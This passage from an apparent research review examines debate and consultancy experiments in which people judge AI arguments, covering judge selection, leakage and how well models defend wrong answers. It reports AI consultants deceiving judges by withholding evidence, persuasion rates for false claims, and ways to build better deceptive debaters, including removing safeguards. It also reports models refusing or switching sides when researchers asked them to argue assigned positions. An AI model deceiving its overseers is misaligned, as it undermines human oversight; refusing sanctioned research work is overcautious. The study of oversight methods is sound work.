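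The method is also laborious, because each gap works only once. Anyone who has judged a debate about a story has read parts of it, so each judge could take only one question per story. One author later remarked that they had to create a new gap every time someone judged a new question, which kept the gap small because the stories take only about half an hour to read. Julian Michael made a related point in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, saying that repeatable sandwiching tests are hard to devise and that hiding a story is a common substitute for the real thing.

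A gap in domain knowledge lasts longer, since someone who knows no chemistry today will know little tomorrow. But it also shrinks, because judges become more familiar with a subject the longer they work on it, as Michael and colleagues observe.

### When judges can skim the text

Two earlier experiments used stories from the same collection and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers wrote one short argument for each of two answers, supporting each argument with up to three quotations. 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then picked an answer. Unlike the judges in the later experiments, they could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds.

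The researchers varied what the workers saw besides the story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Adding quotations raised workers' accuracy on these questions from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well didn't raise it further (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of the respondents said they had ignored the arguments because they didn't trust them.

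One possible reason was that the two writers never replied to each other, so the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a rebuttal to each argument. It also gave judges five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with the opening arguments added, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

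Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their different result. Their debates could last as long as the judge wanted, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story. Khan and colleagues' data count against the first two. Their human judges were exactly as accurate when they only read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters, and their AI judges were already at their best after one or two rounds. This leaves access to the story as the most likely explanation.

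Some arithmetic shows how much a glimpse of the text can conceal. Suppose that judges can find the answer themselves on a share k of the questions, and that debate adds d points to their accuracy on the rest. The benefit over all questions is then only

(1 − k)d.

In the two-turn experiment, judges who saw no arguments were right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer. They would get this score if they had found the answers to about 63% of those questions and guessed between two options on the rest. A real benefit of ten points on the guessed questions would then appear as less than four points overall, and detecting it would take roughly seven times as many judgements.

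The negative results still matter because they came from a different comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who saw well-chosen quotations and no arguments. Michael and colleagues had no quotations-only group, and neither did Khan and colleagues in their experiments with people. So nobody has shown that human judges with no access to the story do better with a debate than with each side's best quotations alone.

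### Judges who don't know the subject

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who lacked knowledge of the subject, so they did not hide any text from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 lay participants judged a single exchange, so that nobody could learn the subject along the way.

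Judges in the main debate condition started below chance and ended at 57.6% accuracy. Judges in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another group read the same kind of debate but then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the final figure was not significantly better than guessing. Lay judges therefore seem to end up a little under 60% accurate after a debate, whichever of the two questions they answer.

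*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar experiment on a subject people hold strong views about. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued for or against each claim with access to the relevant sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

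| Study | What the judges lacked | Before any help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Judges' own estimates near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Scientific sources and expertise | 61–63% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 41–51% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

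Judges were nine or ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every row. This gap is less remarkable than it looks, because the consultant defended the wrong answer about half of the time in all four studies, which lowers judges' accuracy under consultancy. After a debate, judges who did not have access to the story were right 84% or 88% of the time, while judges who lacked knowledge were right 58% or 70% of the time. The studies also differ in their questions, debaters and training, so the missing knowledge may explain only part of this difference. Still, there is no evidence yet that judges would reach 84% or 88% in debates about science.

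Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the ten fields checked them. If some are wrong or arguable, judges' true accuracy could be higher or lower than reported.

### Judges who already believe something

Being ignorant of a topic is different from being mistaken about it. A judge who has never heard of mirror life has no belief to give up, but one who is sure that vaccines don't work has to admit an error. Michael and colleagues' judges had no opinions to overcome, so their study didn't test how mistaken judges respond.

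Carro and colleagues sorted people by what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever existed. About half held the correct belief and half the mistaken one. This balance lets researchers see beliefs change in both directions. A debate that merely makes people doubt themselves will look helpful if all the judges start out wrong, and harmful if they all start out right. Carro and colleagues report that debate corrected far more mistaken beliefs than it overturned correct ones.

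Rahman and colleagues screened judges on their general attitudes to COVID-19, but this did not produce a group that was mistaken about the actual questions. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right on 64.2% of the claims and sceptics on 62.0%. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, which someone who strongly supports masks could easily get wrong.

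Carro and colleagues avoided this problem when they wrote their questions. A person who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the false statement about American policy towards them, because it fits that belief. When a study uses existing questions, it is safer to ask people directly what they think of each claim and how sure they are, and to group people by their answers.

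Dividing judges by attitude also makes one of Rahman and colleagues' results easy to misread. They describe the benefit of debate as largest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The contrast comes from consultancy, after which mainstream judges were 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5.0 points more accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

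How firmly people hold a mistaken belief probably matters more than which camp they belong to. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found larger gains among less confident judges, though the difference could be due to chance. A study whose judges simply don't know the answer is therefore likely to overestimate how well debate would work on people who are confidently wrong.

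### Judges who need no help, and judges who can't use it

If judges can solve the task alone, a study has little left to measure. The two people Bowman and colleagues removed could do this, and the same problem probably affected the experiments in which judges could skim the story. It can affect AI judges too. When Carro and colleagues used several leading models as judges without instructing them to hold a particular belief, the models were already right on 85% to 93% of the claims. Debate significantly helped only one model. The researchers suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models had probably learned most of the facts in training.

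The opposite mismatch, a judge who knows too little to follow the arguments, is harder to notice. Suppose one debater says a reaction will happen because it releases heat, and the other replies that this ignores the change in entropy, a measure of disorder. The reply may be decisive, but a judge who doesn't know what entropy is can only compare how confident the two sound. The layperson who judged Irving and Askell's debate on theoretical computer science was in this position. Even in Michael and colleagues' debates, which were about stories in plain English, 17% of the mistaken judgements involved a judge who had misread the question.

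A low score after a debate doesn't show why the judges did badly. Carro and colleagues' participants may have understood both sides and found them equally convincing, or they may have understood neither. Researchers can check for this in a pilot by asking judges to write down each side's main point and what would settle the dispute. If the judges can't, the researchers need to simplify the debate's language or recruit different judges.

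Between these extremes there should be a range in which judges need help and can use it. Carro and colleagues think that both their results and those of an earlier study by Kenton and colleagues fit this idea. In the earlier study, debate could lower accuracy when an AI judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. But neither their experiments nor any other with human judges deliberately varied the gap, so we can only guess where the range begins and ends. An experiment on chemistry could recruit people whose education ended at school, graduates in other sciences and chemists from neighbouring specialities, and give them all the same debates. If debate helped only the middle group, that would be much stronger evidence for such a range than a comparison across studies with different tasks.

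### Crowd workers, annotators and researchers

The studies chose their judges in very different ways, and gave them very different amounts of practice.

| Study | Where judges came from | How researchers chose them | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Mechanical Turk | Reading test, then attention checks | Feedback after every answer |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Upwork, a site for freelancers | Written application, then the better half of a pilot | A pilot round, then feedback after each question |
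| Michael and colleagues | University debate team and research team | Mostly debating experience or membership of the project | Feedback after every session and group discussions |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto, an annotation platform | 21 of 30, by agreement and quality of explanations | Five weeks of trial rounds |
| Rahman and colleagues | Prolific | 68 of 650, by views on COVID-19 | About seven consultancies or nine debates each |
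| Carro and colleagues | Prolific | English as first language, 95% approval rating | None: one exchange each |

Which of these people best resemble the real overseers of an AI system depends on how the oversight is done. Many RLHF raters do the work long enough to get good at it. Michael and colleagues imagine something similar for debate, with skilled judges who are not experts in the subject and who receive calibration training and continuous feedback. In his talk, Michael added that debate would probably need as much human effort as companies already put into RLHF. Khan and colleagues' annotators are the closest match to such a workforce. People who see one debate on Prolific and never return would probably do worse.

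Other overseers will be specialists, such as a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Specialists know the subject but may not be able to follow the model's reasoning, and these studies have tested that gap least. A layperson's verdict on a story is a poor guide to how well specialists would do.

Researchers are the least typical judges. They know what the study is meant to show and whether they are judging a debate or a consultancy, so they may try harder in one than in the other. They have also thought for months about how a dishonest debater might mislead them. In Michael and colleagues' feedback sessions, participants traded advice on spotting this, and judges learned to ask a consultant to extend a quotation in both directions or show randomly chosen parts of the story, because a liar might then reveal something damaging.

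The two best judges in that study were both authors of the paper, and they were right in all 36 of the debates they judged between them. The other judges were right in about 79% of debates, compared with 84% for all judges together. If every judge had been 84% accurate, two judges chosen in advance would get all 36 right about once in 500 attempts. Picking the best two afterwards makes a perfect record much less surprising, so some of it may be luck. But the better half of the judges all scored at least 90%, and the difference between a careful judge and an average one could well be as large as the difference between debate and consultancy.

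Differences in judges' skill matter most when each method has different judges. A few excellent judges in the debate group could produce a ten-point advantage on their own. This risk disappears if every judge uses both methods equally often, but practice with one method may then help with the other.

Debate may also make judges more alike in accuracy. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied less among judges in debates than in consultancies, mainly because people differed so much in how well they resisted a dishonest consultant. Combining several judges' votes reduces the variation further. With up to six votes per question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Carro and colleagues' lay judges reached 65.3% with a similar method. Pooling ordinary judges may be easier for a real overseer than finding exceptional ones, provided they don't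 all make the same mistakes.

### Screening judges with the task itself

Credentials were a poor guide to who could do the work. Everyone who took the reading test in the one-turn experiment had completed at least 5,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, with an approval rate of 98% or more. The test had five passages of fewer than 200 words, each with two questions, and 151 of the 400 people who took it scored below the required 90%. In a longer test for an earlier group of judges, 63 of 140 failed.

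For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues asked applicants to describe their experience and write a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. They received 144 applications and chose 32 people, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept only the 16 who had performed best.

However, they ranked these people on judgements made after reading the arguments and then opening the story. That probably favoured people who were good at searching a story for the answer, and those people need a debate least. A pretest has to measure the skill that judges will use in the study, so if the experiment will hide the story, the pretest should hide it too.

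A pretest for an oversight study can measure how well candidates answer without help and how well they follow an exchange, using questions that won't appear in the main study. Candidates first answer some questions alone, and those who do about as well as the model leave the study. The rest then judge several finished exchanges, a few of which should be easy for anyone who is following. In the one-turn experiment, the researchers made easy items by replacing the argument or quotations for the wrong answer with ones from a different question. Among workers who had seen at least five easy items, half scored 88.9% or more. The researchers excluded the 6.2% of workers who scored below 60%.

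Short pretests can catch people who guess, but they can't rank good judges. Suppose candidates judge ten debates, each with two possible answers, and need at least eight right to pass. Someone who guesses will pass about 5% of the time, and someone who is right 90% of the time will pass 93% of the time. But a judge with a true accuracy of 75%, who could be suitable, will fail almost half the time. Keeping only the top scorers from a test this short selects partly for luck, so their scores will tend to drop in the main experiment.

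Khan and colleagues did not use correct answers to select judges, because people overseeing a superhuman system would have no answer key. They kept people who often agreed with the other judges and explained their decisions well. Selecting on agreement alone would be risky, because it also favours people who share a popular mistake and penalises the one judge who sees through a clever lie. Reading the explanations helps researchers tell these cases apart, at least while the researchers know more than the judges.

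Researchers should fix the pass mark for any test of judges in advance and report how many people failed, because the results apply only to people like those who passed. At the pass rate of the one-turn study's reading test, an organisation would have to test 16 experienced crowd workers to find ten judges.

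## Can the AI argue well for a wrong answer?

A study of oversight needs an AI that can mislead the judges. If the AI contradicts itself while defending a wrong answer, or admits halfway through that the answer is wrong, judges will do well under almost any method. The researchers then learn nothing about how the method would work against an AI that lies well. This problem is common because companies train most available models to be honest.

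### Code questions for people who can't program

A team at New York University gave up an experiment for this reason. One member explains in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* that the team wanted a wider expertise gap than a hidden story provides, so it asked people with no programming experience to judge questions about code. Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and judges could use a search engine. One program counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", and judges had to decide whether it would return 0 or 1 for the text "Hello world".

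The team ran two pilots with five hired judges, who had all worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments. In each pilot, every judge did two debates and two consultancies, which made ten of each. The first pilot used easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo, and the second used much harder questions and Claude 3 Opus.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right, debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
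| Judge right, consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the right answer, all consultancies | 82% | 70% |
| With an honest consultant | 84% | 65.6% |
| With a dishonest consultant | 80% | 87.5% |

With only ten trials of each kind, the difference between debate and consultancy means little. It is more revealing that dishonest consultants failed in all seven of their attempts across the two pilots. The averages in the table are possible only if five of the ten consultants in the first pilot and two of the ten in the second were dishonest. The one mistake in the second pilot must have involved an honest consultant, because if a dishonest one had won, the average for the two dishonest cases could not have exceeded 75%.

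The judges' comments show why. The consultant defending 1 for "Hello world" could not point to a sentence beginning with "I", so it claimed that the program was counting beginnings in an abstract, metaphorical sense. In a debate about another program, a judge noted that one debater "flat out admitted its own answer" was implausible. Another judge solved a program by working through it step by step, so the expertise gap was also narrower than the team had intended.

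In the second pilot, the team gave the dishonest side more help. A separate copy of Claude 3 Opus altered a step-by-step record of what the program did to make it support the wrong output. This made little difference. Claude also refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the team removed every such hint. On easy questions, it still often refused, or switched sides and argued for the right answer. It did this less on harder questions, but the honest side made many more mistakes on those.

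The team was stuck because the models were bad at defending a wrong answer when they could identify the right one, and they often couldn't identify the right one in cases where they would defend a wrong one.

The post's author wrote, "I don't see this as a negative result for debate", because the high accuracy in consultancy suggested that the setting wasn't valid. The team had included consultancy partly to check the setting, so this explanation was more than an excuse for a disappointing result. The experiment was about AI systems that exploit people's ignorance, but the systems it used couldn't do that.

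### Judges who did better with a liar

Michael and colleagues found the same sign in sessions that used GPT-4 instead of people as the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant was dishonest, but only 74% when it was honest. Dishonest human consultants were much more persuasive and deceived judges 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest that judges did better when the AI lied because catching it in a clumsy lie was strong evidence that it had the wrong answer, while an honest consultant could never offer equally strong proof of its honesty. GPT-4 was also a poor advocate in general. About 26% of the material it quoted as a consultant repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for people. Michael and colleagues think it may have lied poorly partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

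This weakness changes how to read their finding that debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4. Suppose that half of the consultants are dishonest, and that they deceive judges at a rate d. If debate prevented every one of these deceptions and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise by

d/2.

With GPT-4, d was 13%, so preventing deception could have added at most 6.5 points. Michael and colleagues ran fewer than 90 sessions of each kind with GPT-4, too few to detect such a small gain. With human consultants, preventing deception could have added at most 20 points, and debate gained ten. Debate could also have helped by making judges more willing to believe GPT-4 when it was honest, but that is a different benefit from protecting them against deception.

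### What newer models can do

Recent models are often far better at defending false answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people taking an online quiz were paired with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. When arguing for the wrong answer, Claude got people to choose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the human persuaders. Accuracy was 70.2% among people who took the quiz alone and 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer.

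*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to those in an oversight study. The researchers wrote 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, on which students did no better than chance. GPT-4.5 then tried to talk students out of their answers. When students were unsure, it succeeded 82% of the time arguing for the false answer and 76% arguing for the true one, a difference that could easily be chance. Arguing for the truth did help when students were confident. In their first conversations, which were about questions of this kind, GPT-4.5 succeeded 84% of the time arguing for the true answer and 57% arguing for the false one.

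| Who argued | Judges agreed when the answer was right | Judges agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NYU code pilots, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 12 of 13 | 0 of 7 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 13% |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, paid people | 85% | 35% |
| Michael and colleagues, people | about 88% | 40% |
| Liu, Salvi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5, confident students | 84% | 57% |
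| Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5, unsure students | 76% | 82% |

The 88% figure is based on the assumption that half of the human consultants were honest. Jones and colleagues' figures cover only cases where the student had initially disagreed with the AI, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

The table probably overstates how much models have improved, because the tasks differ. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' study lasted just over a minute on average, and the students took part for course credit. The judges in the code pilots averaged seven or eight turns per consultancy and pressed the AI to justify itself. A lie that is convincing in a one-minute chat could still fail under that kind of questioning. Even in the short chats, GPT-4.5 had trouble defending some false positions coherently.

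Some recent models still won't argue for a wrong answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. Their last experiment used four leading models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

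| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | Average change in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations, switching sides just as the code team saw Claude 3 Opus do. A team that chose GPT-5.2 for its dishonest consultant would have had much the same problem, while one that chose Claude Opus 4.6 might have had none. Researchers therefore have to test the exact model they plan to use.

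Researchers also have to test the AI's ability to argue for wrong answers on the questions their own study uses. A model defending a conspiracy theory can draw on the many books and websites that already argue for it. But nobody has written an argument for the wrong output of an obscure program, so the model has to invent one that holds up when a judge asks about a particular line.

### A deception test before the main study

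Researchers can test with little work whether their dishonest side is good enough by running consultancy before they build the rest of the study. They score the sessions with honest and dishonest consultants separately. The deception rate is the share of dishonest consultancies in which the judge ends up favouring the wrong answer. If it falls below a threshold fixed in advance, they don't start the main study.

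Scoring the groups separately matters because very different situations can produce the same overall accuracy. The lay judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, for example, were right about half of the time after consultancy. Judges would score about 50% if honest and dishonest consultants were equally convincing, whether the consultants won every time or only half of the time. They would also score about 50% if they ignored the consultant and guessed. The experiment is a serious test of oversight if the consultants win every time, but not if the judges ignore them.

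The threshold follows from the benefit the main study is meant to detect. If debate prevents a share s of deceptions and has no other effect, accuracy rises by sd/2. To produce a gain of g points, the deception rate must therefore be at least

2g/s.

A ten-point gain would require a deception rate of 20% if debate prevented every deception, or 40% if it prevented half. Half is a reasonable guess, because Michael and colleagues' debates achieved about half of the possible gain. By the 40% standard, their human consultants deceived judges just often enough, but GPT-4 did not.

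A high deception rate alone doesn't show that the AI can argue well for a wrong answer. If the questions are incomprehensible, judges will guess, and a consultant who talks nonsense will "deceive" half of them. So the test must also require that judges do clearly better with an honest consultant than they do alone. This requirement also catches the problem in the second code pilot, where the honest side couldn't reliably make a sound case.

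It also helps to show some judges only the consultant's answer, with no argument. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue against correct answers that students were sure of. A conversation with it changed the students' minds 42% of the time, while a one-line message stating the wrong answer did so 17% of the time. If the two figures had been close, the AI's arguments would have contributed little, and the study would mostly have measured how readily people defer to an AI.

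Judges in the test should work under the same conditions as judges in the main study, especially if they learn the right answer after each question. In the same experiment, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 48% of students who had received no feedback, but only 21% of those who had. Practice matters too. Over the ten questions of Liu, Salvi and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points in total, while the human persuaders' success hardly changed. A deception rate measured on each judge's first question would therefore overstate how often the AI deceives judges in a study where each judge answers thirty.

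Researchers should also check that the dishonest consultant knows the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that defending a wrong answer is not the same as lying, because the model may believe it. They first measured what four models believed about 300 moral and other subjective questions, by asking each question five times and then rewording it. They kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. In the debates and consultancies, models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended their own view. Yet when another AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated the arguments a model made against its own view as better written.

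These results come from questions with no right answer and from AI judges, so they may not carry over to people judging facts. But the same check would help in an oversight study. If a model consistently gives the wrong answer to a question when nobody has assigned it a side, the "dishonest" consultant is arguing for the model's own answer and the "honest" one is arguing against it, so that question shouldn't count in a test of deception.

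The test doesn't have to be large. Suppose researchers run 40 dishonest consultancies and require at least 12 successful deceptions. If the judgements are independent, a consultant with a true deception rate of 40% will pass about 93% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% will pass about 1% of the time. The code team's seven dishonest consultancies were too few to be this precise, though a consultant who could deceive judges 40% of the time would fail in all seven only about 3% of the time.

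### Ways to get a better liar

If the dishonest side fails the test, researchers can replace it with people. The code team could have hired programmers to defend the wrong outputs. People don't refuse, and they can plan a deception over several turns. But they are slow and expensive, and they can only stand in for AI on subjects where some people already know much more than the judges. They also need a reason to make an effort. The human persuaders in Liu, Salvi and colleagues' study wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, which may be part of why Claude did better. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that even their experienced debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies or given up too easily.

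Another option is to give the dishonest side a more tempting wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending wrong answers, but did so less when given the most tempting one. The first code pilot fits this finding. The only two debate judgements marked wrong concerned a program that looks as though it converts 8 to base 3, which would give 22. One line subtracts where such a program would divide, so it returns 222. A debater can make a plausible case for 22, but not for the claim that "Hello world" contains the word "I". However, the most tempting wrong answers are often partly right, which makes the answer key less reliable.

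Researchers can also have the model write several versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. When Khan and colleagues did this with AI judges, accuracy fell in consultancy and rose in debate. They suspect that selection helps dishonest consultants most, because models trained to be honest have more room to improve at lying. Human judges also saw selected arguments, and in about 16% of all consultancies a dishonest consultant won by withholding key evidence. If half of the consultants were dishonest, they deceived judges in roughly a third or more of their consultancies, well above the 13% for GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' study. Khan and colleagues also used a newer model, so the difference can't all be attributed to selection.

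Selecting the most persuasive version of an argument makes a study more realistic in one respect, since training on human approval also favours whatever persuades people. However, Khan and colleagues had an AI model make the selection, and people may find different versions persuasive. AI judges rated two of the study's weaker models very differently, but the two led to very similar results with human judges. Selection also doesn't help if the AI concedes in every version that the answer is wrong.

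In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of argument that fitted a broader position, such as the claim that supersonic airliners never existed. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up agreeing with each other. This rule keeps the disagreement going, but a deceptive AI wouldn't have to follow it. It could concede a small point to win trust, or retreat to a vaguer claim when challenged. It could also pick the false claim that was easiest to defend, whereas the experiment assigned each debater a fixed statement. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore show how debate performs on average, not against the most damaging claims an AI could choose.

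The code team's author put most hope in models trained to be helpful but not to refuse, or deliberately trained to mislead for research. Few researchers outside AI companies have access to such models, and those who do must keep them secure and tell participants afterwards what was false. Removing a model's refusals also may not make it a better liar. Costello and colleagues compared the standard version of GPT-4o with one whose safeguards had been almost entirely removed. The standard version already followed the instruction to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time, and the two versions raised belief by similar amounts, 11.9 and 13.6 points. A model that is bad at lying needs practice at arguing, and one that has learned to lie on request may still behave differently from one that has learned to mislead people because they rewarded it for doing so.

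Since none of these substitutes closely matches a future deceptive AI, it makes sense to use several of different skill and see how accuracy changes. When skilled people replaced GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' study, judges did worse in consultancies but better in debates. Both sides of the debates became more skilled, so the result doesn't show what would happen if only the dishonest side did. A study could test this by pairing the same honest debater with increasingly persuasive opponents.

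## How can the setup give the answer away?

Even if the AI lies well, judges can learn the right answer from something other than the evidence and arguments the oversight method should supply. They may remember it, look it up, or notice that the honest debater always replies faster. Any such route is called leakage. If a leak affects every condition equally, it raises all the scores and shrinks the differences between methods. If it affects only debates, the higher scores look like a benefit of debate.

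One judge in the study by Michael and colleagues seems to have relied on both the debate and a guess about the plot. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater answered that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the other that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge moved from 60% to 99% on the first answer, which was correct. One reason was that the first debater's quotations came from later in the story and the opponent hadn't contested them, which is what a debate should bring out. But the judge also wrote "I feel like the end twist is" that the Cubans are scapegoats. This seems to be partly a guess about how spy stories end, and a judge who is good at such guesses could score well after a poor debate.

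### Is a clumsy lie evidence or leakage?

If honest arguments happen to come with bullet points and dishonest ones don't, the judge can learn the answer from the formatting. This is a flaw in the setup, unlike a contradiction that an opponent forces a debater into, which the method is designed to reveal. A liar who slips up without an opponent's help is harder to classify. For example, Michael and colleagues' judges found that GPT-4 sometimes gave away the right answer when they asked it to summarise the whole story or to discuss the other option.

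One test is whether a more skilled liar could have avoided the slip while defending the same answer. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest side quoted a passage in which he leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. No opponent could have removed that passage from the story, but a better liar could have written a misleading summary. Asking for a summary is legitimate, so this isn't strictly leakage, but success with it may not carry over to a stronger model.

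Recchia and colleagues' first study suggests that a lot can depend on such slips. Each of the 192 participants discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered one of them incorrectly when asked beforehand. Participants got that question right in 72 of the 192 cases, and the researchers examined how they did so.

| What happened in the conversation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both | 40 |
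| Model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| Participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| Participant apparently meant to give the other answer | 4 |
| Participant asked an outside source | 1 |
| Participant already knew the answer | 1 |

Only the last two cases are clearly leakage, though there may be others that participants didn't admit to. But Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other. So many of the 40 successes in the first row could disappear with a better model.

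Researchers can label the sessions in which the AI gave itself away and report judges' accuracy with and without them. The accuracy without them will be too low, because judges were right in most of the excluded sessions, but the two figures together give a range.

### What judges know or can look up

The first risk is that judges can answer from their own knowledge. Michael and colleagues used fictional stories, which made this unlikely, and 97% of their judges' first estimates were between 35% and 65%.

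A judge's first estimate reflects only the knowledge they can use before the debate starts. The judge of the Pashkov debate began at 50% because they had not yet seen any of the plot and so could not guess its twist. Asking judges to explain their verdicts helps to catch knowledge that becomes useful later, and Michael and colleagues did this with a feedback form after every session. Judges are likely to know something even about obscure subjects. Before speaking to the model, Recchia and colleagues' participants correctly answered 55% of two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, and 60% of those on which they said they were doing more than guessing.

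Judges may also find the question online. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers an AI's answer to each of 48 questions and about 20 minutes to check it on the web. Many of the questions came from existing legal and medical materials, so experts helped reword them to stop participants from finding the answer by searching for the exact text. An expert wrote the Lojban questions from scratch.

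Rewording doesn't stop people from doing ordinary research. Ten other people who could use the web but saw no AI answers averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups, and two of them scored 88% and 90%. Web research was part of the task, so this wasn't leakage. But in a study that forbids it, a judge who broke the rule could gain a similar advantage.

A judge might also find a hidden story by pasting a debater's quotation into a search engine. This was possible in the study by Michael and colleagues, who took their stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, but they employed their judges and knew them, which reduced the risk. With anonymous judges, unpublished texts would be safer.

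Even a judge who knows nothing about the subject can sometimes rule out an implausible option. Michael and colleagues guard against this by using the best decoy as the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues wrote false statements to match the true ones in detail and approximate length, but this is hard to get right. One of their false statements was that NASA designed the James Webb Space Telescope in 2023 and that the telescope had not yet confirmed any exoplanets (planets orbiting other stars). Anyone who remembers seeing the telescope's pictures in 2022 can reject this without knowing anything about exoplanets. To catch such mistakes, researchers can ask people outside the team to eliminate one option and explain how they did it.

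### What the two sides reveal as they argue

Style can give away who is lying. Michael and colleagues found that judges had relied on superficial behaviour in 13% of mistaken debate verdicts and 8% of mistaken consultancy verdicts. Rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in 8% of each, though one verdict could have several labels. Style misled the judge in these cases, but it may have pointed other judges to the right answer. Such clues mostly lead to correct verdicts, so researchers who want to detect them have to examine a sample of those as well as the mistakes.

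Michael et al. and Carro et al. gave both sides the same length limits, which removes some differences in style. Michael et al. also hid everyone's identity until after the feedback form, because their 19 participants met repeatedly and could have learned how particular participants lied. On the form, participants had to guess who else had taken part, which lets researchers check whether the blinding worked.

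The time a debater takes to write can also reveal who is dishonest. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer, presumably because it is harder to build a case for a wrong answer, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were ready. In a consultancy, where there is only one speaker, the software could instead release every reply after the same delay, long enough to cover the slowest. The same precautions would apply to AI systems if they take longer to reason when they defend a wrong answer.

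The order of speaking gives the answer away only if it is linked to which debater is honest. Suppose that judges who are guessing choose the second speaker 60% of the time. If the honest debater always speaks second, these judges will score 60% without learning anything from the debate. If each side speaks second equally often, they will score 50%.

Assigning the answers at random achieves this balance on average, but can leave a small study uneven. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the simultaneous openings also stopped the first speaker from framing the dispute and a dishonest debater from fitting a story around the honest one's case. The researchers kept later turns sequential to make the debates easier to follow. Carro and colleagues had both sides write simultaneously in every round, because one of their earlier experiments had found that judges could favour the second speaker. They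 then made two versions of each of their 100 debates, with the arguments in opposite orders, which guarantees a balanced set.

### What carries over to the next question

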